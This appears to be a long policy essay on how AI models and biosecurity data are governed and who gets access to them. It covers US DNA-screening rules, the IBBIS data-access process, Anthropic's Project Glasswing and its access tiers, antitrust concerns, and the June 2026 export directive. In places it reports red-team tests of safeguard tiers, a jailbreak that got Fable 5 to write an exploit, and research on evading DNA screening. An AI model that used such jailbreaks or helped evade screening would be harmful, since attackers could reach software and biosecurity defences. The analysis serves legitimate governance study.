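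The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the most detailed account. It was published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that campaigns for screening laws. Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised.

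Under the policy, NIST will test the software and the suppliers by posing as an attacker, whereas the old framework relied largely on companies to vouch for themselves. Someone who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university, which gives universities a strong reason to watch what their laboratories buy.

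The federal screening policy does not cover private buyers. The NIH guidelines of 1976 had the same gap, which Cambridge closed with an ordinance. According to NTI, suppliers that serve both covered and private buyers may screen everyone but do not have to, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A later president could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

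*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, gives several experts' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, though he found some of its key terms vague. Gronvall noted that it applies only in the United States, and argued for more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

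### Britain, Europe and Congress

The British government published screening guidance in October 2024 that is voluntary, like the American guidance of 2010. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose legal duties on companies selling synthetic DNA. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

American screening rules might spread without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. This seems plausible for companies that sell to American universities, but the incentive would have less effect on a supplier with no customers in the United States.

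Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, whoever pays for the research. It would also set up a programme at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197.

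Neither bill had passed by mid-November 2026. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so supporters would have to reintroduce it. Gammack also mentions a California bill, AB 1864, but fears that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to administer.

### Two bodies that sell no DNA

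Two non-profits now do work that the consortium is badly placed to do. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) opened in Geneva in 2024, after NTI had spent several years preparing it. It has its own board and relies mainly on philanthropic grants. It offers a free, open-source screening tool called the Common Mechanism and works on international standards.

SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation that Esvelt helped to start, screens orders free of charge and is also funded by philanthropy. Its system encrypts each sequence before it leaves the supplier and compares it with an encrypted list of hazards, so SecureDNA does not learn what the customer ordered and the supplier does not see the list.

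This kind of secrecy solves a problem for a trade association, because a biotechnology company may not want anyone to see an unreleased design, least of all a body run by its supplier's competitors. The list of hazards is also sensitive, and each additional company that holds a copy increases the risk of a leak.

The free tools also reduce the cost of entering the market. If Congress made screening compulsory, the consortium's members could comply easily because they already do most of the work, while a small newcomer would have to build a screening system. Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks of legislation, and a rule that only established companies could afford to follow would be one form of it. AEI argues that uniform standards would prevent capture. That is more likely if newcomers can meet the standard with free software that they can use without their rivals' approval.

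Both bodies qualify as neutral third parties, but their independence is limited. They rely on a few donors, and the people who build the tools, fund them and campaign for laws belong to a small network. Sentinel Bio announced in November 2026 that it had hired Tessa Alexanian, who had spent the previous few years building IBBIS's tool. No electorate or government chose either body. Verification by NIST would be the first public check on their software, at least in the United States.

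Another of Sentinel Bio's goals, described by Monrad and colleagues, is for policies and disclosures to leave malicious buyers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. A public table of test results would help honest customers and legislators, but it would also identify the weakest suppliers. The best compromise would probably be to publish aggregate results for the industry and give the details to NIST and each company's management. This resembles INPO's secrecy about individual plants, except that a public agency would hold the ratings.

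### Who may see the hazardous data

IBBIS also decides who may see the sensitive parts of an October 2025 study in *Science* by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues from Microsoft and several other organisations. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the study found a gap in the software suppliers use to screen orders, and that screening companies shipped fixes before publication. The researchers worked entirely on computers and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous.

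The researchers still had to decide what to publish. Other scientists needed the data and code to check the findings and improve screening, but the same material might help someone evade it. They published the paper and gave the sensitive material to IBBIS, which manages access to it.

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS and states his identity, his institution and his purpose.
2. Reviewers with expertise in biosecurity judge whether the request is legitimate.
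3. IBBIS has sorted the material into tiers by hazard, so approval for a harmless summary does not bring access to the most sensitive code.
4. An approved researcher signs an agreement that limits what he may do with the material and whom he may show it to.

Under the arrangement, IBBIS can also release material once it is no longer dangerous, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to help pay for the work.

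The alternatives were worse. Full publication would have been irreversible. If the authors had kept the data, Microsoft employees would have decided which scientists could check Microsoft's work. The consortium would have had a similar conflict of interest, because some applicants would want to show that its members' screening was poor, and others would work for competitors.

The weakest point is accountability. Alexanian, who co-wrote the study, worked for IBBIS at the time, so IBBIS already had a connection to the work it now guards. The company whose researchers led the study provided the money, although it did so as an endowment, which is safer than an annual grant that the donor can threaten to withdraw. No public authority reviews refusals. IBBIS could address some of these concerns, without revealing anything dangerous, by publishing how many requests it receives, how many it refuses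 and why.

The stakes are also fairly low, since a scientist whom IBBIS refuses loses a research opportunity. The same procedure would need much stronger safeguards if a refusal left a hospital or a power company undefended.

### Did the consortium speed up the law or delay it?

On a favourable reading, the consortium worked out what a law should require. Its protocol closely mirrors the federal guidance, and AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes legislation as codifying what responsible companies already do. The 2026 policy still has the main elements of the consortium's protocol, including eight years of record-keeping. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes a prototype dataset that one of the consortium's working groups built for testing screening software.

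The founders had consulted the FBI and other federal departments for more than three years, according to IGSC's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, so the companies and the government probably influenced each other. By 2010, officials could at least see that screening was practical, because companies with most of the market were doing it.

Members have also come to support regulation. NTI reports that major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole domestic market. Their support is partly self-interested, since a law would impose the same costs on rivals who skip the checks, but here their interest matches the public's.

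A federal advisory board recommended government guidelines on screening in 2006. Binding rules with outside testing will take full effect in October 2027, 21 years later, and will still not cover private buyers. On the unfavourable reading, the claim that careful companies had 80% of the market made the problem look mostly solved in the meantime. The consortium's founding announcement invited other companies to join but did not ask Congress to compel them.

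Some experts also preferred voluntary rules. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological weapons, argued in *Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that regulations are slow to write and hard to change when technology moves quickly. He favoured voluntary guidelines, with government policies to encourage good behaviour. He was right that the technology would change. Monrad and colleagues now admit that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, and a law that fixed the methods of 2010 would have become outdated. But a law can require a result and let an agency update the methods, as the new policy does by having NIST maintain the standards.

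Congress quite likely would not have acted anyway, in which case the delay matters less. It never legislated on private recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, when public alarm was much greater. Hopkins names congressional gridlock as a continuing obstacle. The White House took fifteen months longer than its own order allowed to produce a policy that nearly everyone in the industry wanted. The consortium probably made inaction more comfortable, but it does not seem to have been the main cause of it.

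The consortium probably did more to prepare for the law than to delay it, and in the years without a law it made dangerous orders harder to place. Its clearest failure is that it did not require companies to prove, after they joined, that their screening still worked. It could have corrected this without Congress, since it had the members, the protocol and eventually a prototype test set.

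## Project Glasswing: a company chooses who may use a dangerous AI model

Withholding an AI model that finds security flaws can do more harm than withholding data about DNA screening, because people without access may remain vulnerable to attacks that others have learned to prevent. In April 2026 Anthropic had such a model and decided for itself who would get it first.

### The terms of the offer

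On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to release it publicly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. The company said Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

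Anthropic gave three examples of software flaws. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Several flaws in Linux, used together, let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. The developers had fixed all of these, so Anthropic could discuss them openly. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets Anthropic prove later what it knew without revealing the details now.

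Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. Anthropic named eleven launch partners besides itself: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, but Anthropic did not name them in the announcement.

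- **Use.** Partners could look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.
- **Price.** Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After the preview, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that they sent to the model and $125 per million that it produced.
- **Donations.** Anthropic gave $2.5 million to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.
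- **Reporting.** Partners would share what they learned with each other as far as they were able, and Anthropic would publish a report within 90 days.

The credits probably cost Anthropic much less than $100 million, since companies normally charge more for their models than it costs to run them. The cash donations came to $4 million.

Singh, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, pointed out that OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were missing from the coalition while Google, which also makes AI models, was in it. She found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure. Anthropic had not named most participants, so outsiders could not be sure who had been left out.

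### From invitations to applications

Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic began letting partners share their findings outside the programme, with regulators, industry bodies and the public, under the usual norms of responsible disclosure.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company selected partners for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The new partners included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a report that NATO and the European Union's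 cybersecurity agency had also received access.

The same announcement said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic could not vet that many by invitation. On 6 October it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams less restricted versions of its other models. Anyone who does security work can now apply to the combined programme, which has three tiers.

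| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
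| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

According to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company reviews every application for the Specialized tier with the US government, but existing Glasswing members moved into that tier without a new review for the models they already used.

Anthropic tested the tiers with ten simulated cyberattacks, giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results. Without special access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of the 50. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that this success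 rate is effectively the same as the model's rate without safeguards.

Some blocks remain at the Red Team level, such as the one on deploying ransomware. But for attacks like those in the test, protection at that level depends on Anthropic choosing trustworthy customers and noticing when one misbehaves. Much of the vetting relies on judgment. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for refusal, including the legal environment an applicant operates in, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. An applicant whom Anthropic turns down can reapply to the company after seven days. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

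### What the model found, and what anyone fixed

In a progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. While testing Mythos, Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Mozilla's figure is probably better evidence than the total, because Mozilla had to accept each flaw as real before fixing it.

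Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. When the model flags a possible flaw, one of six outside security firms usually tries to reproduce it. If the flaw is real, a report goes to the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, and they write a patch. Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without this check. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November on its public dashboard.

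| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws they knew about. In May they had patched 75 of the 530 most serious ones, or 14%. Anthropic said then that many patches would arrive soon because most reports were recent, but it acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since the November total includes minor flaws and Anthropic kept sending new reports. Still, the model is finding flaws much faster than volunteers can fix them.

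Records of unfixed flaws are also worth stealing. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, observed that a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every software project people had heard of.

The October figures for partners' own systems are much larger. Help Net Security reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that developers had released over 9,300 patches, equal to about 7% of the total number of flaws, and that the data came from only 33 organisations.

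CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. By June it had announced about 200 partners, roughly six times the number in the survey, so the estimate seems to assume that partners outside the survey found nearly as many flaws each. That is doubtful, because about three-quarters of the partners joined only in June, and organisations with impressive results have more reason to answer a survey.

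Almost five months into the project, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's published records with each other in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. He found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger showed only 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic had also reported 18 flaws that maintainers had already fixed.

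### Was it marketing?

Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying it had built a model too powerful to sell. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic released too few details for anyone to check its data. Singh mentions critics who see the secrecy as a marketing gimmick. She recalls that OpenAI once held back GPT-2 as possibly too dangerous, and that the large-scale harms it feared did not appear after release.

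Some evidence comes from outside Anthropic. Anthropic's May report cites the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. The Decoder (2026) describes data from the research group Epoch AI showing that public reports of serious flaws began to climb sharply in April and reached about 1,500 in June. The timing is consistent with an effect from Project Glasswing, although OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defence probably contributed.

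Earlier models were also improving quickly. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* records that an AI model first discovered a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found over 500 such flaws. Schneier is therefore right that other models could also do this work. But the British tests and Mozilla's experience make it hard to believe that the danger was mostly invented. Anthropic could have been both seeking publicity and giving an honest warning.

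### The argument for a head start

If the danger was real, Anthropic could not safely release the model to everyone, because attackers would have received it on the same day as defenders. Keeping it from everyone would have been safe only while nobody else had a comparable model. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that in about six months freely downloadable models would match the leading ones at finding bugs, and that every ransomware criminal would then be able to find flaws and turn them into weapons. (Platformer's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

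Giving the model to some defenders first was therefore reasonable, and somebody had to choose them. Anthropic told Platformer that before the launch it had briefed senior US officials, including staff at the federal agencies for cybersecurity and AI testing, and had offered to help the government evaluate Mythos. It was unclear whether the government had accepted. There was also no public licensing system that Anthropic could have handed the decision to.

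This is a good defence of what Anthropic did in April, but it gets weaker as time passes. Making the first choices in an emergency does not give a company the right to keep making them. Anthropic suggested in its launch announcement that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be the ideal home for the work "in the medium term". Six months later, it moved Glasswing's members into a programme that it runs itself.

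A better reason for starting with a small group is that each new user is another way for the model to reach criminals. Supply is not a reason, apart from computing power, because a model does not run out as a stock of vaccine does. Suppose each organisation adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious leak or misuse, independently of the others.

- With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%.
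- With 200, it is about 18%.
- With 5,000, it is over 99%.

Anthropic could not have reached hundreds of thousands of defenders this way. To reach that many, it needed either to limit what each user could do, as the October tiers do, or to give people the model's results without access to the model.

### A small browser maker left out

The harm from waiting depends on when attackers get a similar model. Consider a hypothetical browser maker with two million users, far below Anthropic's figure of 100 million people. Its large rival joins Glasswing on 7 April. Suppose each browser has 300 serious flaws that Mythos could find, and that public models can find only a tenth of them, roughly in line with Mozilla's experience. The large company can fix 150 flaws a month and the small one 50.

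1. By early June the rival has fixed all 300. The small company, using a public model, has found and fixed 30. It cannot find the other 270.
2. On 21 August Anthropic starts offering scans by Mythos 5, the successor to the preview model, to business customers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model instructions. The small company buys the service and begins fixing 50 flaws a month.
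3. In early December, six months after Anthropic's forecast, other companies might have comparable models. The small company has fixed about 170 more flaws, and 100 remain.
4. In early February 2027 it finishes. If comparable models take the full 12 months and arrive in June 2027, it has four months to spare.

If it had received Mythos on 7 April, it would have finished in early October, two months before the earliest date in the forecast. The exclusion therefore does no damage if Anthropic's longer estimate is right. If the shorter one is right, the exclusion exposes two million people who had no say in it. The outcome would have been much worse without the August service, because 270 flaws would still have been open when attackers got the tool.

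If Anthropic could help only one of these companies in April, it was right to choose the larger one, because a flaw in its software endangers far more people. But scanning the small company's software and giving it a list of the flaws would have been much less risky than giving it the model. Offering such scans in the spring could have avoided most of the harm to small firms, though Anthropic may not have been able to offer them, since it said in May that nobody had yet built strong enough safeguards for a general release.

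Many small browsers use the same open-source engine as Google's Chrome, so their makers would have benefited from Google's fixes to the shared code. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so a company that is slow to adopt it may be worse off than before.

### The antitrust objection

Singh gives nearly the same example, with Google as the rival, to show that Glasswing might break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. She makes two arguments.

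One antitrust concern is that partners were to share technical findings and best practices privately with one another. The US Department of Justice holds that exchanging information can be illegal even if nobody fixes a price. Companies that regularly discuss their systems may start to behave alike in the market.

The other is about exclusion. If competitors jointly refuse to deal with an outsider, courts may treat the refusal as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. Members of Glasswing could secure their products before their rivals could, and the rivals might look less safe after Mythos became public. Singh notes that CrowdStrike, a large security company, was in the coalition while smaller security firms were not.

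The argument about exclusion depends on who chose the partners. Section 1 applies to joint action, and Anthropic appears to have chosen them itself, so the partners may never have agreed among themselves to keep anyone out. A court would probably ask whether existing members had influenced the choice of new ones. The May rule change weakened the argument about information because it let partners tell outsiders what they had found. Anthropic's later expansions also shortened the period of exclusivity.

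Singh proposes that the coalition's companies ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department could examine whether security required the restrictions, how long they should last, and how the companies would confine their discussions to security. It could also check that partners did not use Mythos to improve their commercial products. The department issued several such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment. A letter does not rule out later enforcement but makes it much less likely.

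This seems an easy and sensible precaution. It would have let an outside authority examine the membership rules within weeks, under existing law. Its weakness is that antitrust lawyers ask whether a restriction harms competition more than necessary, and legitimate control depends on more than that. For example, a programme that admitted every American browser maker on equal terms could satisfy the lawyers but leave foreign hospitals undefended.

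### Whose defenders come first?

Choosing who gets a defensive tool first can also mean favoring some countries over others. An American technology company will naturally think of the firms whose software Americans rely on. In a smaller country, the obvious defender might be the government's cybersecurity agency, which might fail a test based on codebase size because it has no widely used software.

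If Anthropic adopted the simple rule that access should go first to people who defend the common good, it would have to decide which governments qualify. Two factions might both claim to be a country's legitimate government and ask for help protecting its networks. If an elected government started jailing its opponents after receiving the model, Anthropic would have to choose between leaving that government with a powerful tool and removing a defence that the country's hospitals relied on. A powerful state that Anthropic had refused might threaten a weaker state that had the model.

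These are foreign policy decisions, and Anthropic already has to make some of them to apply its published reasons for refusing access. It has to judge a government to decide whether that government could force an applicant to hand over its access.

The US government's role in the top tier adds a check by officials who answer to voters, but only to American voters. A European power company that applies for Specialized Access must now satisfy both a foreign company and a foreign government. An international body could in principle do better, but setting one up would probably have taken years, and the head start was expected to last for months.

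### Hall's conditions for credible self-governance

Hall is more hopeful. He is an academic who has advised technology companies on governance for eight years and helped design Meta's Oversight Board. In *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* he argues that Glasswing could grow into a self-regulatory body for the whole AI industry. He draws four conditions for credible self-governance from earlier cases, including the nuclear utilities' institute: independent assessment by experts, incentives that put non-members at a disadvantage, participation broad enough to prevent free-riding, and an external backstop such as a regulator, an insurer or a court.

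Glasswing's record on these conditions is poor so far.

- **Independent assessment.** Hall describes the partners as testing and vetting the model before its release, but their main task was to use it on their own software. The outside security firms check whether a flaw is real. They do not check who gets access.
- **Costly exit.** A software company loses a good deal by staying out. A rival AI developer loses very little, and it is the one whose behaviour self-regulation would need to change.
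- **Broad participation.** OpenAI is outside. Hall thinks that without it the project looks like a club led by Anthropic.
- **External backstop.** No public body has clear rules for overseeing the project, although an American export order in June, which told Anthropic to suspend all access to Mythos 5, proved that the government could intervene.

Hall proposes a body with its own board and funding that every leading developer would join. The large cloud companies could refuse to host models that lacked its certification, much as building codes and insurers made Underwriters Laboratories' private safety mark nearly compulsory for electrical goods. The body would publish its tests in advance and decide quickly, so that developers would know what to expect. He also wants it to cover more than cybersecurity, because he thinks the public's main worry is that a few companies are making decisions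 that belong to everyone.

Hall points to Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act for enforcement. A company that publicly joins a code and then breaks it may be liable for deceiving the public. The Digital Advertising Alliance, which sets privacy rules for online advertisers, works this way and has brought more than 120 compliance actions. The approach needs no new law, which is an advantage while Congress is slow to act. But it only makes companies keep the promises they choose to make, so a developer could escape it by promising little or by leaving the code.

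Hall recognises that a badly designed body could become a cartel whose members withhold licences from competitors. This is a serious risk for his own plan because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own the largest cloud services, are all Glasswing partners, and Google competes directly with the developers whose models it would be refusing to host. Someone outside the industry would therefore have to hear appeals.

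### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI responded to Glasswing with its own security initiative. In the announcement Hall quotes, OpenAI promised to make the tools as widely available as possible and to "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn't". Hall reads this as a criticism of Anthropic's hand-picked list. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* reports that OpenAI then offered a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a large group of partners.

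OpenAI gives security professionals access mainly through a vetting scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. A scheme like this has more procedural legitimacy than private invitations, because people who know the criteria can prepare for them and can complain if the company ignores them. OpenAI still has discretion, since someone there must decide which uses are legitimate and whose identity documents to accept.

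Anthropic's October programme closed most of this gap, because it also publishes criteria and takes applications. Escape, a software security testing company, announced that it had joined both companies' programmes in the same month. One vendor's announcement is weak evidence that the two companies are looking for similar customers.

OpenAI also chooses who may use its models' most dangerous functions, and it became more selective as the models became more dangerous. In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, the company's new flagship. The version for the general public refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that it planned to widen access and relax the safeguards through Daybreak.

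The small browser maker can now apply to two companies, which gives it some protection against an unreasonable refusal by either. Competition could also push both companies to vet applicants less strictly, as it can with suppliers of synthetic DNA.

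## Governments and access to Anthropic's Mythos models

OpenAI and Anthropic chose who could use their most dangerous models, but the US government could overrule them. It did so in June 2026 by barring foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. European and British officials could only ask the company for access. An elected government's decision should have more input legitimacy than a company's, but officials made most of these decisions in private, and the public may not have gained much control.

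### The White House plan to vet models

On 4 May 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the Trump administration was considering an executive order to give the government access to new AI models before release. According to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), a working group of officials and company executives would develop the options. Under one option, intelligence and cybersecurity officials would run the review but might not be able to block a release. Hatheway objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that companies should not help design the reviews of their own models.

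President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). BGR, a lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. The signed order cut this to 30 days, though some industry officials had wanted 14. It also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the agencies had to consult.

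The text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary scheme.

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests, how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners receive it.
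4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the details. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing of AI models, and that nobody can enforce any right under it against the government.

The White House therefore kept early review but made participation voluntary for companies. Under the scheme, public officials would help pick partners, whereas Anthropic had picked its first ones alone. But a hospital left out would have no right to an explanation, and outsiders could not check whether the government applied its secret threshold consistently.

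### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had given the government a preview before the release and worked with it to reduce the risks.

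Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, says that Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any "foreign person" access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. The order applied to foreigners both in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees.

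Americans could legally have kept using both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

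Lutnick's letter cited legal powers but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found the jailbreak. Reddie writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

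Officials may also have acted because they feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report of this fear, which came from a single source. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern. The Commerce Department did not publish the letter or explain the decision, so outsiders could not tell which concern had prompted it.

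### A new use of export law

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows Commerce to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows it to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

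To apply these provisions to Anthropic, Commerce had to rely on some new assumptions.

- **A model is a controlled technology.** A rule issued in January 2025 covered a model's weights, the numbers that a developer sets by training it, but not the model as such.
- **Using a model over the internet counts as an export.** Commerce had taken the opposite view of cloud software in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the law already covered it.
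- **A risk from a few countries can justify restricting everyone.** The military intelligence rule concerns specific countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreigner, whatever the country or purpose.

Sending a private letter was less unusual. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters to semiconductor companies about particular customers in China. This letter, by contrast, covered roughly 95% of the world's population.

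An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The argument looks strong, but Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautions against assuming it would win, because courts give the government considerable leeway on national security.

When Commerce writes a regulation through the ordinary public process, the people it affects can comment on a draft. Hoefer is concerned that a series of private orders can gradually come to work like a regulation without anyone having had that chance.

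### The case for the order, and Anthropic's reply

The government never published a full defence of the directive, but there is a reasonable one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so only safeguards kept the public from capabilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release widely. If someone had found a general way around those safeguards, waiting months for a public rule would have been reckless, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. A short interruption is easy to reverse, unlike a wave of break-ins at hospitals and banks.

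Some of the lawyers who doubt the legal basis accept parts of this argument. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual support to the worry about foreign military intelligence. Just Security adds that Commerce may be left only with private orders to individual companies unless the government is willing to consider broader AI safety rules.

Anthropic disputed the facts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). TheEXACT paper says that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. It adds that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the order did very little to keep the demonstrated capability from foreigners, who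 could get it from other models.

This account comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake. But Amazon helped review the evidence, and other researchers could repeat the tests on the weaker models. Anthropic also says the government's testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong before and after it improved them.

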